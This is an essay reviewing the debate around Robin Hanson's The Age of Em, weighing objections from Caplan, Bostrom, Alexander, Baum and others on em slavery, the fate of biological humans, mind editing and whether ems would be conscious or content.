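Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, warns of the conjunction fallacy, in which extra details make a story more convincing even as they make it less probable. Professional scenario writers usually deal with this by writing several scenarios to cover a range of possibilities, but Hanson writes one and places it somewhere in the middle. Sandberg likes the approach and expects the book to become a classic, partly because it contains so much to disagree with. He suggests looking for the smallest change in the assumptions that would transform the outcome, such as making change slow or em lives precious. He thinks the economic argument would hold up fairly well even if the sociological details were wrong, though he doubts the generalisations about foragers and farmers.

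The calculation about 30 claims is reassuring only if the claims are independent. Suppose instead that all 30 depend on a single premise that is 80% likely to be true. If the premise is true, so are all the claims, and if it is false, they are all false. Each claim still has an 80% chance of being right, but there is a 20% chance that all 30 are wrong. Caplan thinks the book rests on such a premise and that the premise is false.

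### Would employers copy the most docile people?

Caplan complains that Hanson's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". Hanson often argues that ems would do what humans do in the same situation, but he also says that employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve their employers without complaint. In an answer that Hanson added to *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, Caplan says that no standard academic theory covers who gets copied, and that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if employers copied such people and enslaved them.

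Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan used a random number generator to pick them, commented on 23 passages and lowered his verdict to 80% wrong. Hanson then did his own count, setting aside four passages that he thought Caplan had misread, couldn't judge or had disputed only over a word. Of the other 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected 12, or 63%. Half of the 12 rejections came from the assumption that ems would be like robots. Without those, the figure falls to 31%.

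These percentages measure agreement between two economists, not accuracy, and they come from only 19 passages. But they show which parts of the book depend on em psychology. If ems were as docile as Caplan expects, clans might never form and ems would have little use for personal identity or excuses, but signal delays would be just as long.

Hanson replies that docility isn't what makes people productive. The most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and employers often want workers who are creative, take initiative and persuade others. He found no data on docility itself, but personality researchers group it with passivity. Passivity correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but more strongly with neuroticism, which hurts.

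Caplan could reply that today's most productive people are free to quit, so studies of them don't show whom an owner would choose. An owner cares about how much of a worker's output he can keep, so a brilliant em who bargained hard might be worth less to him than an obedient one. This is a fair point about routine work, but it is much less convincing for managers, designers and salespeople, whom Hanson's em economy also needs.

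### Slaves and oarsmen

Caplan (2016) sets out why he expects a large majority of ems to be slaves in effect:

1. Most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't either.
2. Humans would at first decide whom to copy and how the copies lived. If nothing moral or legal stood in the way, slavery would be an option.
3. Apart from morals and law, owners have only one selfish reason to avoid slavery, which is that they don't know how much each worker can do.
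4. Copying removes this problem. An owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see what they achieved, and then demand as much from every other copy on pain of torture.
5. Treating ems well would cost more and more as their numbers grew, and ems selected for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

Hanson says that threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical labour. Caplan answers that the research behind this claim covers workers who can quit. His main example of terror working on a complex job is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose top scientists feared execution if they failed and built a bomb quickly. But Stalin also gave his leading bomb scientists money, houses and honours, so the example doesn't show what fear alone would have done.

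In *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first ems would therefore be volunteers, mostly well-paid people at the height of their careers, and they wouldn't volunteer for slavery. This argument applies only to the early ems. Hanson says that attitudes could change later, and that if slavery were legal, copies of one enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector. Most ems would fear theft of their minds partly for this reason.

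He also argues that owning ems would bring little profit. A free em would work for little more than it costs to run, and a slave would cost about as much to run. If hardware costs $2 an hour and the wage is $2.10, an owner gains at most ten cents an hour, and has to pay for training and guards out of that. So slavery would be profitable only if slaves worked better than free ems.

The Overcoming Bias post *Oarsman Pay Parable* explains why Hanson thinks harsh punishment usually wouldn't get good work out of ems. If a boss can watch each rower in a galley, a whip works. If he can see only how fast the ship moves, he has to punish everyone or no one. If he knows only when the ship reached port, he can't tell bad rowing from bad weather, and harsher punishment doesn't help. Complex jobs are mostly like this last case, because the boss has to trust workers to act on things he doesn't know. Angry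 workers can also do damage that nobody will trace to them. Caplan's test copies would show what an em can do in general, but not what it should have done with a particular customer.

Hanson draws partly on a quick review of research on slavery, in which skilled slaves and those in cities were treated better than field hands. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that some of the review's statements are wrong and others are disputable. He first cites Hanson's estimate that slaves made up about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. In 1860, slaves were nearly a third of the population of the slave states. The error makes large-scale slavery look rarer than it was, but it doesn't affect the point about how skilled slaves were treated.

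Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, added an objection based on em speeds. If a human owner checked on his workers once a day, each kilo-em would work for almost three years between inspections, like a sailor on one of the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner could appoint ems as overseers, but then he would have to trust them, and firms that gave their em managers more freedom would probably do better.

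Part of Hanson's own scenario supports Caplan here. Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't tell from real life. He thinks an em who suspected a test would be especially loyal. An owner could use the same method to keep slaves obedient without watching them constantly. It would work best where the owner could easily define good work. Hanson accepts that slavery under full control would probably be more efficient in some jobs, if the law allowed it.

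## What would happen to biological humans, and would an em world be good?

In Klein's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that all humans would have to retire soon after ems arrive, but that their combined wealth would grow fast, making them very rich as a group. They would live away from the few dense em cities, which would leave them most of the Earth, at least for a while.

He thinks ems are so similar to people that if they are better at one job, they will probably be better at nearly all of them, as cars are better than horses at nearly all transport. People would then have to live on what they own. *The Age of Em*, as Baum quotes it, says that humans who own parts of the em economy could keep substantial wealth, and that everyone else is "likely to starve".

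Owning a little would be far better than owning nothing. Suppose the economy doubles every month and investments grow as fast. Someone with $1,000 in shares could then spend $1,000 a month without the shares losing value. At a return of 5% a year, the same income would require $240,000 in shares. Actual returns might be much lower, and land and food might cost more, but someone with no shares would gain nothing in any case.

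Supporting the people who own nothing would be cheap. Paying $10,000 a year to eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, roughly 70% of what the world now produces. If the economy doubled every month, the cost would fall below 0.02% of output after a year. If it doubled only once a year, the cost would be about 2% after five years. People would starve only if nobody shared, and a modest tax or enough charity would prevent that.

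Hanson advises people to get assets or insurance before the change starts, because he thinks it could then take as little as five years. Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 17*, quote a similar idea for whole countries, in which the government would buy every citizen a mixed portfolio of shares at 18 and stop them from selling it straight away.

Hanson also suggests teaching children to be willing to emigrate to the em world. Emigrating would mean being scanned, and the first scans would probably destroy the brain. In Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he says that employers would soon want younger and more flexible minds than the first ems had. Companies would then ask parents for permission to destructively scan very promising children.

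### Why Bostrom's humans are poorer

Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes makes much the same assumptions: cheap substitutes for human workers, light regulation and secure property rights. Human wages then fall to about the price of the substitute, which may be too little to keep a human alive, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Bostrom compares people to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more useful before cars and tractors replaced them.

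But humans, unlike horses, can own shares in whatever replaces them, and falling wages won't make them poor if they own enough. Bostrom instead expects poverty because of population growth. In one passage, he describes a world where most humans are "idle rentiers" who barely get by on savings or state support and can't afford the anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality that exist. Grace, in *Superintelligence 18*, thinks this is not especially likely. She says humans would do well if they had some investments, didn't lose too much to theft or clever manoeuvring, and didn't multiply too fast.

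Hanson and Bostrom mostly consider different lengths of time. Hanson describes a year or two, which is too short for many births, while Bostrom looks further ahead. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), he explains that people are rich today because output has grown faster than population, and that this depends on people wanting few children and taking years to raise them. Uploaded minds could copy themselves almost instantly. A state that promised every upload a minimum income and let them copy freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

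A guaranteed income could work for humans but fail for ems, unless someone limited copying or made each em support its own copies. A member of Grace's reading group proposed giving each family of copies one vote and one basic income, whatever its size. Another member pointed out that copies gradually become different people, and that the law would have to decide when a copy could leave its family.

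### Would ems leave human property alone?

Hanson bases his hope for humans on a comparison with retirees, in a passage Caplan quotes at length in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Workers today don't kill retired people and take their savings. That would endanger the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and workers have personal ties to the retired. Ems wouldn't expect to become human, but they would expect to retire, and retired ems would be slow and vulnerable, like humans.

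This would protect humans only if they and the ems depended on the same courts, banks and laws, and if ems believed that robbing humans would put their own savings at risk. The second condition looks fragile, because governments have often taken a minority's property and left everyone else's alone. A law that seized property only from biological humans might not make a retired em fear for its own savings.

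Caplan makes two objections that seem to contradict each other. One is that Hanson makes the humans sound worse off than they would be. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's wealth, Caplan writes, nobody would call them marginalised. In his reply to Hanson, he asks whether anyone feels sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble the cars. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he was using the words of people in his audiences. They minded no longer being at the centre of events, he says, even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world.

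Caplan is right that these humans would be rich, but his claim that they would be "ultimately in charge" is doubtful. Peter McCluskey's point that human owners could rarely inspect fast ems applies to shareholders as well as slave owners. Shareholders could collect dividends without having much control.

Caplan also objects that the humans would not stay rich for long. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he says, the chance over one human year would be about 40%. That figure assumes about 100 generations in the year. At Hanson's typical em speed of a thousand times human, each generation would last only ten years of em time, and the chance would be much lower if generations were longer.

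| Length of an em generation | Generations per human year | Chance of seizure in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% |
| 100 years | 10 | 5% |

Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is not the same as "don't worry", and that he can say little about what happens after the em era. Caplan found this evasive and asked what was wrong with his own argument, which he said implied that ems would probably wipe humans out within a year. That conclusion is too strong, because 40% is less than even odds and taking people's property is not the same as killing them. The 0.5% is also an invented number. The risk might fall if each generation of ems inherited a longer tradition of respecting human property, or rise, as Caplan expects, if ems came to see themselves as a separate people. But Caplan has found a real weakness in the comparison with pensioners, because humans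 are safe for one year only if the ems' institutions hold for about a thousand years of em experience.

In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan explains that his two objections apply to different kinds of ems. If ems are like robots, as he expects, humans will stay rich and in control. If they are like people, as Hanson says, they will probably do terrible things to the first humans they meet.

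Baum also thinks Hanson is too optimistic. He expects ems to "trick, threaten, or otherwise entice" humans into giving up their wealth, which wouldn't require a revolution. Some of this could be legal. Strong property rights don't protect people from bad deals, and a kilo-em has more than 16 hours to think for every minute a human spends reading a contract. Humans could hire ems to advise them, and rival advisers would have some reason to expose one another, but few humans could check the advice. Baum concludes that humans would die out or, at best, scrape by. That seems too confident, because ems compete with each other and some would earn their living by looking after human clients.

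Caplan also complains that only about 2% of the book is about biological humans. Hanson says very little happens to them during the em era. Caplan is surely right to find this odd. Nearly everyone on Earth would stop working within a few years, and many would become extremely rich, yet the book says little about how happy they would be, how many children they would have, or what would become of their politics and religion.

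### The case for em lives

Hanson told Klein that he is describing the em world, not advocating it, but he does defend it. He argues that ems would not go hungry or get sick and could retire comfortably. Nearly all of them would be poor, so poverty would be less shameful than it is in a rich society. There would also be many ems, perhaps trillions, and he expects most to think their lives worth living.

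Hanson also warns readers against judging too quickly. In a passage that Grace quotes, he compares people who reject the em future to parents considering disowning a child for, say, refusing to fight in a war or working for a cigarette company. Such parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their deepest values, and get to know the child's life. Foragers despised the way farmers lived, and farmers criticised industrial society. Hanson accepts that some readers will study the ems and still want to disown them, and tells those readers, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

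Scott Alexander takes up this challenge in his otherwise admiring review of the book. He agrees that our ancestors would be horrified by us, and that a world of happy ems who work eighteen hours a day is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds. But he points out that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food, little crime and full employment. Alexander thinks that people who say they will accept whatever their descendants value are usually imagining values slightly more progressive than their own. He is willing to call his own values provincial and arbitrary and still defend them against a future that violates them.

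Neither Bostrom nor Hanson can prove the other wrong about whether an em world would be good. Hanson's advice to look closely before judging is sound, but a close look can also confirm that something is bad. The ems' approval of their lives is also weaker evidence than it seems, because employers would have chosen them partly for their willingness to live this way.

### Who would decide how ems feel?

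The large number of ems helps Hanson's case only if their lives are good. Suppose we rate lives on a scale where zero means no better than not existing. Ten billion humans at 8 total 80 billion, while a trillion ems at 2 total 2 trillion. Someone who cares about the total should then prefer the ems, and someone who cares about the average should prefer the humans. But if the ems' lives rate −1, both should prefer the humans, and adding more ems makes the total worse.

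*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2017), an online excerpt from *Superintelligence*, argues that nobody knows whether that number would be positive. Surveys put people's average happiness at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Bostrom considers this a poor guide to ems. Their mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so it would not have to depend on their surroundings. In a competitive market, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood was most profitable.

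That might be joyful eagerness, which could make the em economy close to paradise, or an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. Bostrom considers the possibility that humans are cheerful partly because good spirits once showed others that a person was healthy and popular. Employers who could inspect an em directly might have no use for such a signal. His worst case is a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break, in 49 years, will also be its death. He doesn't predict this, but he thinks the uncertainty is a reason to ensure that somebody could step in if things went wrong, and that ems whose lives had become unbearable could end them.

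Someone could set an em's mind to feel anxious even in beautiful virtual surroundings, which is a serious problem for Hanson's reassurances.

### Editing the worker

Alexander expects owners to change much more than mood. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he argued that fierce competition between minds that can edit themselves and one another would strip away whatever didn't add to output, including love, family, art and hobbies. In his review of *The Age of Em*, he gives the example of stimulants such as Adderall, which keep people focused but have physical side effects and can be addictive. Ems have no bodies, and an employer could apply the drug's effect to one part of an em's brain and reload a backup if something went wrong. A boss might also control the part of the brain that produces feelings of reward, which Alexander considers worse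 than slavery.

Alexander calls the extreme outcome the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers, then its inventor and chief executive, with machines. Eventually algorithms own it, and its batteries go into trucks that carry materials to other companies like it. The economy keeps growing, but nobody benefits. He thinks heavily edited ems would be parts of such an economy and "would no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay".

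In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. He argues that breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, and that a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. People who only do the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help build them. He points out that Alexander works full time as a psychiatrist and still writes long essays, and doubts that Alexander would be more productive on drugs that made him forget sex and daydream less. Because these traits helped our ancestors compete, Hanson expects employers to repair and reuse them.

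That is a good answer to the idea that employers would strip ems down overnight, but a weaker one to the idea that ems would change slowly. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that an em that did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over an industry. Thirty such improvements would cut the computing power needed by 96%, and the thirtieth version might have little in common with the first.

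McCluskey had a similar argument with a commenter called Paul under his review of *Superintelligence*. He noted that the few drugs that improve people's work, such as caffeine and modafinil, hardly change who they are, while drugs that strongly affect personality usually make people less productive. He took this as evidence that human minds are already near a local optimum. Paul replied that someone who could experiment until they found an improvement, and do this dozens of times, would end up with something fairly far from human. Today's drugs are weak evidence about what such repeated experiments would produce, since nobody can test them on thousands of identical brains. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances, and his defence of human habits is strongest for the first ems.

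### A rich world with nobody in it

Bostrom's most extreme fear is that competition could eliminate consciousness. In the 2004 paper, uploads start paying for specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and then their personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans, lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually there may be no human-like minds left, only modules and combinations of modules that feel nothing. *Superintelligence* calls the result "a Disneyland with no children", a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody to enjoy it.

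Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans. He thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons. He argues only that a world without conscious minds is possible. It might not happen if consciousness is necessary for intelligent work, or if separate modules cooperate badly. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to say how likely either is.

Bostrom points out that being outcompeted doesn't have to mean extinction. Beings who still enjoyed life could keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank. Alexander imagines humans in something like Amish communities, living comfortably on their investments while the economy carries on around them, and considers this much better than we have any right to expect. Bostrom doubts that such groups could survive indefinitely against competitors who cared only about growth. If evolution does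 favour such competitors, he thinks the only remedy may be a singleton able to control evolution, since any smaller group that restrained itself would lose ground to those that didn't. He therefore sees dangers in a world without a single power in control, although *Superintelligence* is best known for its warning about a machine that nobody can challenge.

### Which disagreements are about values?

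Hanson says that Alexander accepts nearly everything in the book about what would follow from cheap ems, and disagrees only about how likely they are and how good their world would be. He accuses Alexander of seeing no value in people absorbed in their work. But Alexander was describing workers incapable of thinking about anything else, and Hanson doesn't expect such workers to be the most productive. Much of this dispute is therefore a factual one about what employers would gain from editing minds.

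Caplan's approval of the em world also depends on a factual question, whether ems would be conscious. He doubts it, and says in his post about slavery that enslaved ems would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". He therefore calls a future of docile em slaves and rich humans a great outcome. That future would be an enormous atrocity if he is wrong about consciousness. If he is right, the trillions of em lives that Hanson considers worthwhile would have no moral value. His readers asked which part of the brain an engineer could leave out to get the work without the experience, and his post has no answer.

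Caplan and Baum would have much less to object to if everyone agreed that ems were conscious and content, that editing left them recognisably human, and that biological humans kept their property. Alexander could still say that a life of almost constant work is a poor one, even for someone who wants no other, and more evidence about ems would not settle that disagreement.

The distinction matters for policy because Hanson's book proposes subsidies to speed up the arrival of ems. Baum calls this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous", given what could happen to humans and how little the book says about whether anyone should create ems. He is right about the subsidy for speed, which makes sense only for someone confident that ems would have good lives and that humans would survive their arrival. Hanson offers only a reasonable hope that humans would survive. The same passage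 also proposes subsidies to make the transition smoother and more equal. These are much easier to defend, since giving shares to people who own none would help them whatever the ems' lives felt like.
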